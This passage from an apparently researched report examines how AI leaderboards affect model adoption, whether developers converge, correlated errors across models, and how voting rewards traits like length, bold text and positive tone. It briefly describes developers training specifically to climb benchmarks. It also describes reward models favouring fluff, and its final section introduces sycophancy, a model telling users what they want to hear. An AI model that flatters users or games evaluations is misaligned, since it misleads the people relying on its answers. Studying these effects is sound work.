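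Downloads became less concentrated among a few developers for several years, then began to concentrate again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40–60% of downloads. By 2025, developers outside the top 20 had increased their share from about 20% to more than half. But two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together received 14% of downloads in the most recent year. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeated the analysis with a six-month age limit and with no age limit, and found the same fall and rise in concentration.

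No model came close to dominating. DeepSeek-R1 had the most downloads among models released in the study's final year, with 2.8%. Its share was small partly because the site hosts models for images, speech and many other purposes, which don't compete with each other.

On OpenRouter, by contrast, use became more dispersed from 2025 onwards. Both trends can be real. OpenRouter also carries closed models, such as Claude, that nobody can download, and a person who tries ten models adds to ten download counts but may send nearly all their tokens to one. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter's data, arguing that its selection of models and customers is too limited and that its counts overrepresent models people can't easily reach through other services.

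### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

The leaders among open models have changed too often for any one to have locked in the market. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, whose trained weights anyone can download, and counted their derivatives, which are new versions that other people make by training a model further. Models from the French company Mistral were the basis for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, while Qwen's rose from 1% to 69% in about two years.

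The changes were even faster on OpenRouter. Lambert and Brand had data only for the monthly top ten models, in which Llama's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, when no Llama model was still in the top ten. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% by January 2026.

Early popularity has also been a poor guide to later popularity. Using 20 days of download data from early 2025, Bhandari and colleagues predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand put the total at 24.8 million in May 2026, more than a year later. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but different methods could hardly explain a 50-fold gap.

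Derivatives are a likely source of increasing returns, which can lock in an early leader. Someone who wants a model for medical notes, or one small enough for a laptop, is more likely to find a suitable version of Qwen than of a rival with few derivatives. Conversions to more convenient formats probably have the same effect, because each one makes a model easier to use. Three groups that mainly convert other developers' models received over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data, and they have an obvious reason to convert popular models first.

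But Mistral and Llama both had this advantage and lost it. Tools that work with many models may have made switching easy, or the newer models may have been good enough to justify the effort. Llama lost only part of its advantage. It still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives after a year with few releases, and one researcher in *The Trust Paradox* said that the original Llama and Llama 2 designs were still used in research. Existing work probably keeps an old model in use long after new users have stopped choosing it.

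Derivative counts have some of the same faults as download counts. Lambert and Brand attribute a sudden jump in June 2024 mostly to spam, even though they had excluded models with five downloads or fewer. Qwen also comes in many small sizes, which are cheap to adapt and quick to test. Its 69% share therefore reflects what is practical to modify as well as which model people think is best.

### Price, customization and habit

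Some large companies have explained their choices to Congress. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. They concluded that companies were adopting the models for their low cost, the freedom to customize them, and performance close to that of the best models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

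IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and has paid Alibaba nothing for them. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 to run. It could switch away from most of them fairly easily, but one is so deeply embedded in a larger system that replacing it could take six months.

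Companies like these probably don't pick a model just because it ranks first. DoorDash's engineers tried models from at least six Chinese developers, and the committees' evidence included companies' internal evaluation records. A leaderboard could still have influenced which models they tested, since even careful buyers need a shortlist and some way to learn that a cheap model performs almost as well as an expensive one. The three companies aren't representative, because the committees chose them for using Chinese models and the chairs wanted to make a case against depending on those models.

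Price also influenced the choices of five of the eight researchers in *The Trust Paradox*, one of whom used only free versions apart from a single paid subscription. Seven of the eight wanted leaderboards to show costs. In the Stochastic Parrot's analysis, a model that cost ten times as much as another with the same score was used for about 70% fewer tokens. The analysis covered only 26 models, so the true figure could be anywhere from 95% fewer to 90% more.

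Good documentation may also attract users. Wu and colleagues compared the most downloaded tenth of their 66,909 models with the bottom four-fifths. The popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and code. Given a random pair of one popular and one unpopular model, a statistical model using 31 such features, none of them a leaderboard rank, could identify the popular one 86% of the time. But documentation may not explain the popularity, since developers with many users have more reason to write it, and well-funded teams tend to produce both good models and good instructions.

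Hugging Face's lists could also cause some herding. Users can sort models by downloads or by likes, and Wu and colleagues note that models higher on a list are easier to find. This resembles the ranked list in Music Lab, but Hugging Face has two lists, and they often differ. The rank correlation between downloads and likes was only 0.36, so people who sort by likes see noticeably different top models from people who sort by downloads.

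### Why rank and use would correlate anyway

Suppose nobody ever looked at a leaderboard. Good models would still score well on tests, and people who tried them would still like them. If quality explained 80% of the variation in models' scores and 50% of the variation in their use, and nothing else connected the two, their correlation would be

√(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63

An observer who saw a correlation that strong might easily conclude that people were following the ranking, when in fact its influence was zero.

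The weak link between scores and OpenRouter traffic could also hide real herding. For example, reaching first place might raise a model's use by 25%, while a price twice that of its nearest rival reduces its use by 20%. The two effects would cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so the top model would be no more popular than its rival even though the ranking had a large influence.

Comparing only models with similar benchmark scores only partly separates the effect of a model's rank from the effect of its quality, because users notice things that benchmarks leave out, such as tone or reliability on long jobs. If Arena's voters notice them too, a model's Arena rank will predict its use among models with identical benchmark scores, even if users have never heard of Arena.

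The timing of adoption also doesn't show whether people follow the rankings. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one on Arena in December 2024, and that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. They suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption because people tend to pick the best open model available. That would be herding if people were reacting to the rank, but not if they had tried the models and preferred them. Most of the delay between the two dates may have occurred because a newcomer can lead in monthly downloads for a long time before its total catches up.

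Raman and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation. They note that the models change at the same time as competition between developers does, which makes it hard to tell what caused what.

### Comparisons that could isolate the ranking

To measure herding, a researcher needs something that changes a model's rank without changing the model, its price or its publicity. Close contests nearly provide this, because luck can decide which of several close rivals comes first, as simulated reruns by Xu and colleagues showed. On Arena, two nearly equal models sometimes swap places because of a few more votes. If people follow the ranking, use of the model that moves up should rise relative to use of the other over the next few days.

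Such a study would need many of these swaps. Suppose a model's use relative to its rival's normally varies by about 20% from week to week, and moving up to first place raises it by 5%. A researcher who compared the week before each swap with the week after would need about 250 independent swaps for a good chance of detecting the effect. If the effect were 20%, about 16 would be enough. The researcher would have to leave out swaps that coincided with a price change or a new release. Counting new customers would also be better than counting total tokens, since a company that needs six months to replace a model won't switch within a week of a swap.

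Much of the data needed to test whether people follow the rankings already exists. Raman and colleagues matched dated Arena snapshots to daily OpenRouter traffic for 213 models, though for other purposes. Researchers could also compare Hugging Face models that have almost the same number of downloads but fall on either side of a page break in a sorted list.

Sudden corrections to a ranking offer a second possible test. On May 19, 2025, Arena began to adjust its default scores for style, so that models gained less from features such as long answers and heavy formatting. Some models would have gained or lost places overnight without having changed. A researcher could check whether the ones that rose also gained users over the following weeks. But the correction also gave people new information, so someone who left a model after learning that it owed its score to formatting would be responding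 sensibly to evidence.

A ranking's effect on adoption is hard to isolate during a scandal because other things change at the same time. Llama's traffic on OpenRouter collapsed in the months around the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, when Arena had ranked a version of the model that differed from the one people could download. But Meta's reputation also suffered, many users were disappointed with the model itself, and strong Chinese rivals were arriving. Nobody can tell from the traffic how much of the fall was due to the ranking.

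Closing a leaderboard would remove its influence, so if people had been following it, the top-ranked models should then lose some of their advantage among new users. This is an imperfect test because operators are most likely to close a leaderboard that people have already stopped reading, and its former readers can switch to another with a similar ranking.

An experiment with randomized display order would show most clearly whether people follow the rankings. A leaderboard could show statistically tied models in different orders to different visitors, without misleading anyone, and record which models they went on to use. If about 2% of visitors tried a given model, two groups of 50,000 would probably be enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a percentage point. A site with tens of millions of monthly visitors could run that test in a day.

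Even this experiment would miss some of the herding. In the example of the 1,000 people, it would detect the 50 who read the ranking but not the 200 who copied them, because those 200 never visit the site. Colleagues who had seen different orders would also influence each other, making the two groups more alike. Music Lab prevented this by keeping its worlds separate. A leaderboard could partly do the same by showing everyone in the same company or university the same order.

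A search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that used any of these designs to measure how an AI model's rank affects its adoption, though some may have been published elsewhere. Sadeghi and colleagues call for this kind of work, including studies that track how seeing a leaderboard changes which model a person picks. The closest experiment is probably Shen and Sood's on Python packages, which changed popularity counts but not ranks.

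## Whether competing for the same ranking makes models alike

Developers see the same rankings as adopters, but they can respond by changing what they build. If they all work on whatever raises a model's score, their models could end up with the same strengths and weaknesses. Researchers call this monoculture, after the planting of a single crop. Competition could also make models less alike, since a company that is unusually good at one thing may win more contests by concentrating on it.

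Raman and colleagues built a game that allows either outcome, then examined how developers' Arena ratings changed over two and a half years.

### Investing to win

In the game, each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. Its production function, meaning its own way of turning money, data and staff time into results, determines how good its model becomes at each. The developer then earns

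payoff = average over rivals of (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …) − cost of total investment

Here p₁ is its chance of beating a given rival on the first capability, and w₁ is how much that capability counts. The weights add up to 1. A quality that the ranking leaves out, as it may leave out safety, has a weight of zero and earns nothing. The chance of winning depends on the gap between the two models' levels:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−gap))

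This is Arena's formula on a different scale, with one unit equal to about 174 Arena points.

Raman and colleagues prove that if returns on investment diminish fast enough, there is a Nash equilibrium, a set of investments in which no developer could do better by changing only its own.

They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two models' capability profiles. For two capabilities, with levels (a, b) and (c, d), it is

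cosine = (ac + bd) / (√(a² + b²) × √(c² + d²))

The cosine is 1 when the levels are in the same proportion, even if one model is twice as good at everything. It is 0 when each model has only the skill that the other lacks.

### When methods are similar and when they differ

Take two developers and two skills that count equally. Suppose that investing x in either skill gives both developers a level of ln(1 + x), and that each unit of investment costs 1/18. The benefit of investing slightly more in a skill is

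weight × p(1 − p) × extra skill per unit invested

The middle term is how fast the chance of winning rises with skill. It is largest when the contest is even. Two identical developers will be level, so p is 1/2, and they stop investing when

1/2 × 1/4 × 1/(1 + x) = 1/18

This gives x = 1.25 for each skill. Both developers build the same model, and the cosine is 1.

Raman and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists for identical developers, provided returns diminish as required. They also show that if the equilibrium is stable, small differences in method change the result only slightly. The cosine then falls short of 1 by at most an amount proportional to the square of the difference in methods, so halving that difference cuts the maximum shortfall to a quarter.

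Now suppose each developer is only a quarter as effective at one of the skills. Developer 1 gets ln(1 + x) from investing in the first skill but ¼ ln(1 + x) from the second, and developer 2 has the reverse. In the proposed equilibrium, each invests one unit in its better skill and nothing in the other. Developer 1 then leads by ln 2 on the first skill, which gives it a two-thirds chance of winning there and a one-third chance on the second. In both cases p(1 − p) is 2/9. The benefit of investing slightly more is therefore

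first skill: 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18

second skill: 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36

The first equals the cost and the second is half the cost, so developer 1 has no reason to change. Larger changes don't help either, because returns diminish throughout. Developer 2's position mirrors developer 1's, so it has no reason to change either. The two profiles have a cosine of 0.

These developers invest in different skills because each has a comparative advantage, meaning it is relatively better at one skill than its rival is. That advantage has to be fairly large. If each developer were more than half as effective at its weaker skill as at its stronger one, the second benefit would exceed 1/18 and both would start to invest in both skills.

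The ranking itself doesn't push the two developers in different directions. When one has a chance p of winning, the other has 1 − p, so p(1 − p) is the same for both. Their incentives differ only because their methods do. The competition gives users better models, but neither developer gains from it, since each still wins half its contests overall, as it would have if neither had invested.

### Different methods, nearly the same model

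Very different methods can still produce similar models. In another example by Raman and colleagues, each of the two kinds of investment, here called data and staff, affects both of a developer's skills. The table shows how strongly each kind raises each skill.

| | Developer 1, data | Developer 1, staff | Developer 2, data | Developer 2, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on first skill | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
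| Effect on second skill | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The ranking gives the first skill a weight of 35% and the second a weight of 65%. Developer 1 spends only on staff and developer 2 only on data, because those are their best ways to raise the second skill. Developer 1's model reaches 0.022 on the first skill and 0.326 on the second, while developer 2's reaches 0.021 and 0.292. The cosine similarity between the two models' skill levels is 0.99999.

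Much of this similarity comes from how the ranking weights the two skills. If it counted them equally, developer 2 would split its money evenly between data and staff, developer 1 would spend a little on data, and the cosine would fall to about 0.89. Only the scoring rule has changed, so this difference is due to the ranking's influence on development.

### Two and a half years on Arena

Raman and colleagues could not retroactively change Arena's scoring rule, so they could only observe how ratings developed. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used eight of Arena's categories: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations and English.

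The cosine formula can't use Arena's ratings directly, because only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Raman and colleagues therefore took each developer's highest-rated model at each date and subtracted the developer's overall strength and the category's average from its rating. The remainder shows where a developer does better or worse than expected.

These relative strengths were hardly more alike than expected by chance. The average cosine similarity between developers was −0.048, compared with −0.051 when the researchers shuffled the developers at random within each category. Some developers did resemble each other. Google and Meta tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and multi-turn conversations and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic were stronger in instruction following and longer queries.

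Some strengths and weaknesses also persisted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better than expected in every quarter or worse than expected in every quarter. Cohere always did better than expected in creative writing, for example, and Anthropic always did worse than expected in English. Chance would almost never produce such long runs if the quarters were independent, but they aren't, because a developer's best model can stay the same for several quarters.

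This is decent evidence that developers' models haven't all become identical. But it can't rule out that they moved in the same direction, because subtracting the category average removes anything they have in common. If every developer had put its effort into coding and neglected creative writing, the remainders would look the same as if none had. One would expect a shared ranking to cause that kind of movement. The relative strengths grew at first and later shrank, which may mean that profiles have started to converge, or only that ratings in general have moved closer together.

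### Catching up

Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. Raman and colleagues examined 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top model, and estimated

improvement in a category = 0.48 × gap to the best rival + adjustments for the developer, category and quarter

If a developer trailed by 50 points in mathematics and 20 in coding, its next model would tend to gain about 14 points more in mathematics than in coding, other things being equal. The coefficient has a standard error of about 0.12 and was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. It was 0.46 in 2025 and 0.85 in 2026.

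Chance could produce part of such a pattern. If a model's mathematics rating is too low by chance, the gap looks too large, and so does the next model's improvement. Raman and colleagues split 116,257 Arena contests at random into two halves and rated the same models on each. Chance alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, too small to explain the coefficient of 0.48, which is already corrected for this error.

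But their data give little sign that developers were chasing the leader. If they were, of two developers with equally weak models, the one facing the stronger leader should have improved more. When the researchers separated the effect of the leader's strength from that of the developer's own weakness, the leader's strength had a coefficient of −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12. Improvement was related to the developer's own weakness. Some of that relationship could arise without competition, since a model that is unusually weak at mathematics by chance will often have a more normal successor.

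The leading models' scores have also moved closer together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the first-place model's lead over tenth place shrank by 53%, over twentieth by 61%, and over fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold.

A longer leaderboard would account for some of this. If abilities follow a bell curve with a constant spread and the number of models grows from 100 to 400, the expected gap between first and fiftieth place shrinks by about 27%. More competitors near the top still means more choice for users, and use on OpenRouter spread across more models over much of this period.

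Raman and colleagues say their study doesn't show that leaderboards caused any of these patterns. Developers also read the same research, hire from each other and sell to many of the same customers. Any of these could help a weak developer catch up even without Arena.

### A prize for first place

In the game so far, a narrow lead is worth very little. Moving from one Arena point behind a rival to one point ahead raises the expected win rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Investors, journalists and buyers may care much more about who is first. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, studied a game in which developers earn a reward for their rank and can raise their scores by training specifically for the benchmark:

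payoff = reward for rank − cost of benchmark training

If first place is worth $10 million more than second, and the second-placed developer could overtake the leader by spending $2 million on such training, it will. The leader, which has the better model, can then retake first place by training too. If the leader gets so far ahead that overtaking it would cost more than $10 million, the second developer stops spending. But then the leader would do better to cut its own spending, which makes it vulnerable again.

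Chen and colleagues prove that this never settles. In any equilibrium, the last-placed developer would spend nothing, since spending that doesn't improve its rank is a waste. The next one up would then have nothing to defend against, and so on to the top, so nobody would spend anything. But if nobody spends anything, overtaking is cheap and somebody will do it. An equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbours on the leaderboard,

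cost of overtaking ≥ extra reward for the higher rank

When a stable ranking exists, it orders the models by their underlying ability. The main danger is therefore an endless race rather than a stable ranking in the wrong order. The race is most likely where models have nearly equal scores, as they do at the top of many current leaderboards, and where moving up one place brings a large reward. Rewards that decline gradually from rank to rank weaken the incentive to race. Raman and colleagues get a similar result in their own game when the chance of winning rises very steeply once one model pulls ahead.

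This game can't show whether models' profiles become alike, because it gives each model a single level of general ability. It does imply that rivals will spend money on the same narrow tasks.

A small amount of training for a benchmark can change how models rank on it. Chen and colleagues trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They estimated that 18 training steps, or 144 examples, would have been enough to change the models' order. If the organizers first gave every model 3,000 steps of the same training, a developer would need another 384,668 steps to overtake a competitor. That last figure is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of about 3,000 steps, so it is mostly a sign that overtaking would become impractical.

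### When users can pick a model for each task

The value of a distinctive model depends on whether users can find it when they need it. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, assume that people choose a model separately for each task and usually, though not always, pick the better one. If an existing model has value 5 on a task and a newcomer has value v, users choose the newcomer with probability

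1/(1 + e^(5 − v))

Suppose there are two tasks, the existing model has value 5 on both, and the newcomer's developer can divide a fixed total between them.

| Newcomer's total | Split evenly | Win rate | All on one task | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 27% | 8 and 0 | 48% |
| 12 | 6 and 6 | 73% | 12 and 0 | 50% |

A weak newcomer does better by specializing, because it would lose most contests if it spread its strength across all tasks. A strong one does better as a generalist, because once it wins nearly every contest on a task, improving further there barely raises its win rate. Donahue and Raghavan prove that any newcomer with enough total strength will equalize its win rate across tasks, so its strengths will follow the same pattern as the existing market's.

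Users would prefer the strong newcomer to specialize. If it puts its whole total into one task, users can turn to the existing model for the other, and the average values of the answers they choose on the two tasks add up to about 17. If it splits its total evenly, the sum is about 11.5.

The same logic applies to small improvements. With two developers, p(1 − p) is again the same for both, so if each wants a higher win rate, both will work on the task where the contest is closest. Donahue and Raghavan show that users would gain most if the two developers prioritized the tasks in opposite orders.

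They suggest multiplying a model's chance of being chosen by the value of its answer, which rewards improvement even on tasks the model already wins. In an experiment with scores from a benchmark of 13 conversational tasks, this encouraged only limited specialization, because no model could score above 10 on any task. A newcomer with 120 points to distribute put 10 into each of 12 tasks and none into the thirteenth. If it had aimed for the ordinary win rate, it would have scored between 6 and 10 on every task. The theory's large gains from specialization depend on a developer being able to keep improving at one task without limit.

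Win rates encourage similarity in this game but can sustain differences in the one by Raman and colleagues, mainly because the games are built on different assumptions about developers. Donahue and Raghavan assume that a developer can move ability freely from one task to another, so no developer has a lasting advantage in any task. Raman and colleagues allow developers to have different talents. The strengths that persisted on Arena suggest that some developers do, but nobody has measured whether their advantages are as large as the theory requires.

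Ordinary competition for customers may lead developers to build different models, because a developer whose model gives the same answers as its rivals' has to share customers with them. Raman and colleagues cite Raghavan's 2024 paper *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* as showing that competition can encourage developers to differentiate. They see a shared ranking as working against this, because it can draw every developer's investment toward the same capabilities.

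### What similarity costs

Monoculture can do harm even when the tool everyone uses is the best one available. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that gives both the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

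Suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings, a firm's hire is worth the following amounts on average.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
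|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $124,100 | $122,900 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets $123,600, less than the $124,100 each would get if both kept their own evaluators. The shared ranking hurts the second firm to hire, because it has to take the second name on a list that may be wrong. A fresh evaluation would give that firm a separate chance to spot the best remaining candidate.

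Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly natural conditions, some slightly better algorithm has this effect no matter how accurate the firms' own evaluators are. But the loss here is less than 0.5%, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. The firms wouldn't both adopt a less accurate algorithm, and both would gain from a more accurate one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

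The people being judged may lose more than the firms. A candidate wrongly rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, they will all make the same mistake. Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes.

### Similar profiles and shared errors

Two models can have identical profiles without sharing errors. Suppose both answer 80 of 100 coding questions and 60 of 100 mathematics questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss about 16 of the mathematics questions. If they fail on the same questions, they will both miss 40. One model can catch many of the other's mistakes only in the first case.

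Different profiles don't guarantee different errors either. One model might miss 10 coding questions and 40 mathematics questions, and another the reverse. If the second model also misses the first's 10 coding questions, and the first also misses the second's 10 mathematics questions, neither can correct the other in the other's stronger subject. The differences that Raman and colleagues found on Arena are therefore weak evidence of whether models miss the same questions.

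In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which had 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks.

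Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Competition for the same scores could produce this pattern, but so could the test questions themselves. As models improve, the questions they still miss may increasingly be those with a misleading option or a mistake in the answer key, and good models would tend to give the same answers to both kinds.

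Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés for job openings and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared errors may not explain every rejection.

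Shared mistakes also distort evaluations in which one model grades another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. In Kim and colleagues' tests, graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

### How much agreement is too much

The meaning of these measurements depends on how often unrelated models would agree. Assuming random guessing underestimates this agreement, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all wrong answers and the others 15% each, two unrelated models that both answer wrongly will pick the same option 0.7² + 2 × 0.15², or 53.5%, of the time, which is close to the 60% on HELM.

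Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer option. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Difficulty matters because even unrelated models tend to get the same easy questions right. If two such models answer every easy question and half of the hard ones correctly, on a test with equal numbers of each, both score 75%. They will be right or wrong together on 75% of questions, more than the 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²) one would expect from their scores alone.

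But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real monoculture. The analysis estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, it classes the questions they miss as hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models from HELM, those models seemed unrelated, but their similarity became visible as other companies' models were added. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

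For HELM, Jo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method couldn't detect the similarity. The Hugging Face data were clearer, with models falling into two clusters that roughly matched their developers and model families, but not overall accuracy or particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that these models shared some errors beyond what ability and difficulty could explain.

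Models with a common origin can be similar in this way even without any competition for rank. Rankings may still contribute indirectly by influencing which models people choose to adapt. According to Lambert and Brand's count, most new derivatives of open language models are based on Qwen, and models built on the same base are likely to inherit some of the same mistakes. If developers chose Qwen because it ranked highly, herding among adopters would have made the next generation of models more alike, but Qwen's practical advantages could also explain the choice.

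## Which traits and research questions the rankings favour

Rival developers can give their models the same habits without copying each other if each keeps the version of its model that scores best on the same ranking. Traits that tend to accompany high scores then become more common, whether or not they benefit users.

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, has people vote on them, and releases the one with the highest score. The versions also differ in how long their answers are. If scores and lengths both follow bell curves, the released version will differ from the average one by

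expected change in a trait = r × 1.54 × standard deviation of the trait

Here r is the correlation between the trait and the score, and 1.54 is how many standard deviations the best of ten scores typically lies above the average. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and a correlation of 0.3 with the score, the released version's answers will be about 46 tokens longer than average. Five rounds would add about 230 tokens if each new set of versions varies as much as the last.

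A trait that correlates with higher scores becomes more common, whatever causes the correlation. Longer answers, for example, may score higher because voters like them or because the training that makes a model more accurate also makes it wordier. A trait that lowers scores becomes less common, even if users would be better off with more of it.

Details of the scoring can affect which traits score well. Arena's Agent Arena, which ranks models on tasks they carry out with tools, includes a steerability score. Until September 30, 2026, according to Arena, this score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A careless model that needed ten corrections and acted on nine would have scored 90%, while a careful one that needed two and acted on one would have scored 50%, although both left one mistake unfixed. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. It doesn't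 report that anyone exploited the old rule, but a developer who kept the top-scoring versions could have unintentionally selected more careless models.

### Length, formatting and tone

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, measured the effect of style on votes in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It added style to the regression that produces the ratings, so that an answer's length has a coefficient just as each model does:

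log-odds that A beats B = A's strength − B's strength + 0.249 × length difference + smaller terms for lists, headers and bold text

length difference = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B), measured in standard deviations

Dividing by the total makes a 20-token difference count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520.

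If two models were equally strong but one always wrote answers one standard deviation longer, that model would win 56% of contests between them. The ordinary formula would rate it 43 points higher, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. The adjusted formula attributes those 43 points to length and rates the models equally. Lists, headers and bold text had smaller effects, with coefficients of only 0.02 to 0.03. When LMSYS left length out of the adjustment, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists.

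*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the most recent large study of style, analysed 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models. The votes came from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. In a regression that included all the study's measures of style, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to a 52.6% win rate between otherwise equal answers. The equivalent win rate for length was 52.0%. Varied vocabulary, which Arena's adjustment doesn't cover, had the largest positive association, at 53.9%.

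These advantages are small in any one contest, but they can move a model many places in the rankings when many models have similar ratings. The table shows some of the largest moves.

| Model | Ranking | Rank before style adjustment | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 6 | 11 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 16 | 10 |
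| GPT-5.3 | Compar:IA, July 2026 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | Compar:IA, July 2026 | 2 | 28 |

The evidence doesn't support treating the adjusted ranks as the true ones. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with each of the seven than the raw ranking did, though the differences could be due to chance. Better models may organize their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some real differences in quality. Arena stopped adjusting its web search leaderboard for style in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there.

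People who talk with a model for longer may care less about formatting. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with a win rate of 53.7% when people voted after a single exchange, and 50.8% when they voted after longer conversations. But people chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

Tone also correlates with votes. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw win rates don't control for which model wrote each answer, and LMArena had noticed that newer models seemed more expressive. In the regression, a very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficients are measured in standard deviations, which understates the effect of a tone that few answers have.

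Answers have changed over time, as we would expect if developers select for these traits. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared answers in Arena contests from the summer of 2024 with answers from April to July 2025.

| Average answer | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Pieces of bold text | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Bulleted items | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Share with an emoji | 2% | 15% |
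| Share with a positive tone | 12% | 18% |

The changes are consistent with the selection explanation but don't prove it. The mix of questions also changed. Among English conversations, requests for practical guidance, where lists are useful, rose from 10% to 19%, while writing tasks fell from 23% to 14%. Developers also learn from their own customers, who may like the same things as Arena's voters. Not every developer moved in this direction, since Anthropic's models kept giving shorter answers than most and their tone hardly changed.

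Training methods can exaggerate the traits that voters like. Many developers train a model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and found that they favoured long, structured and jargon-heavy answers more often than people did. A developer who trains against such a reward model could end up with a model whose answers have more of these traits than people want.

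### Flattery and confident errors

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to measure than length because agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement and to rate each answer's agreement on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit approval. The model's judgments matched human labels about 92% of the time.

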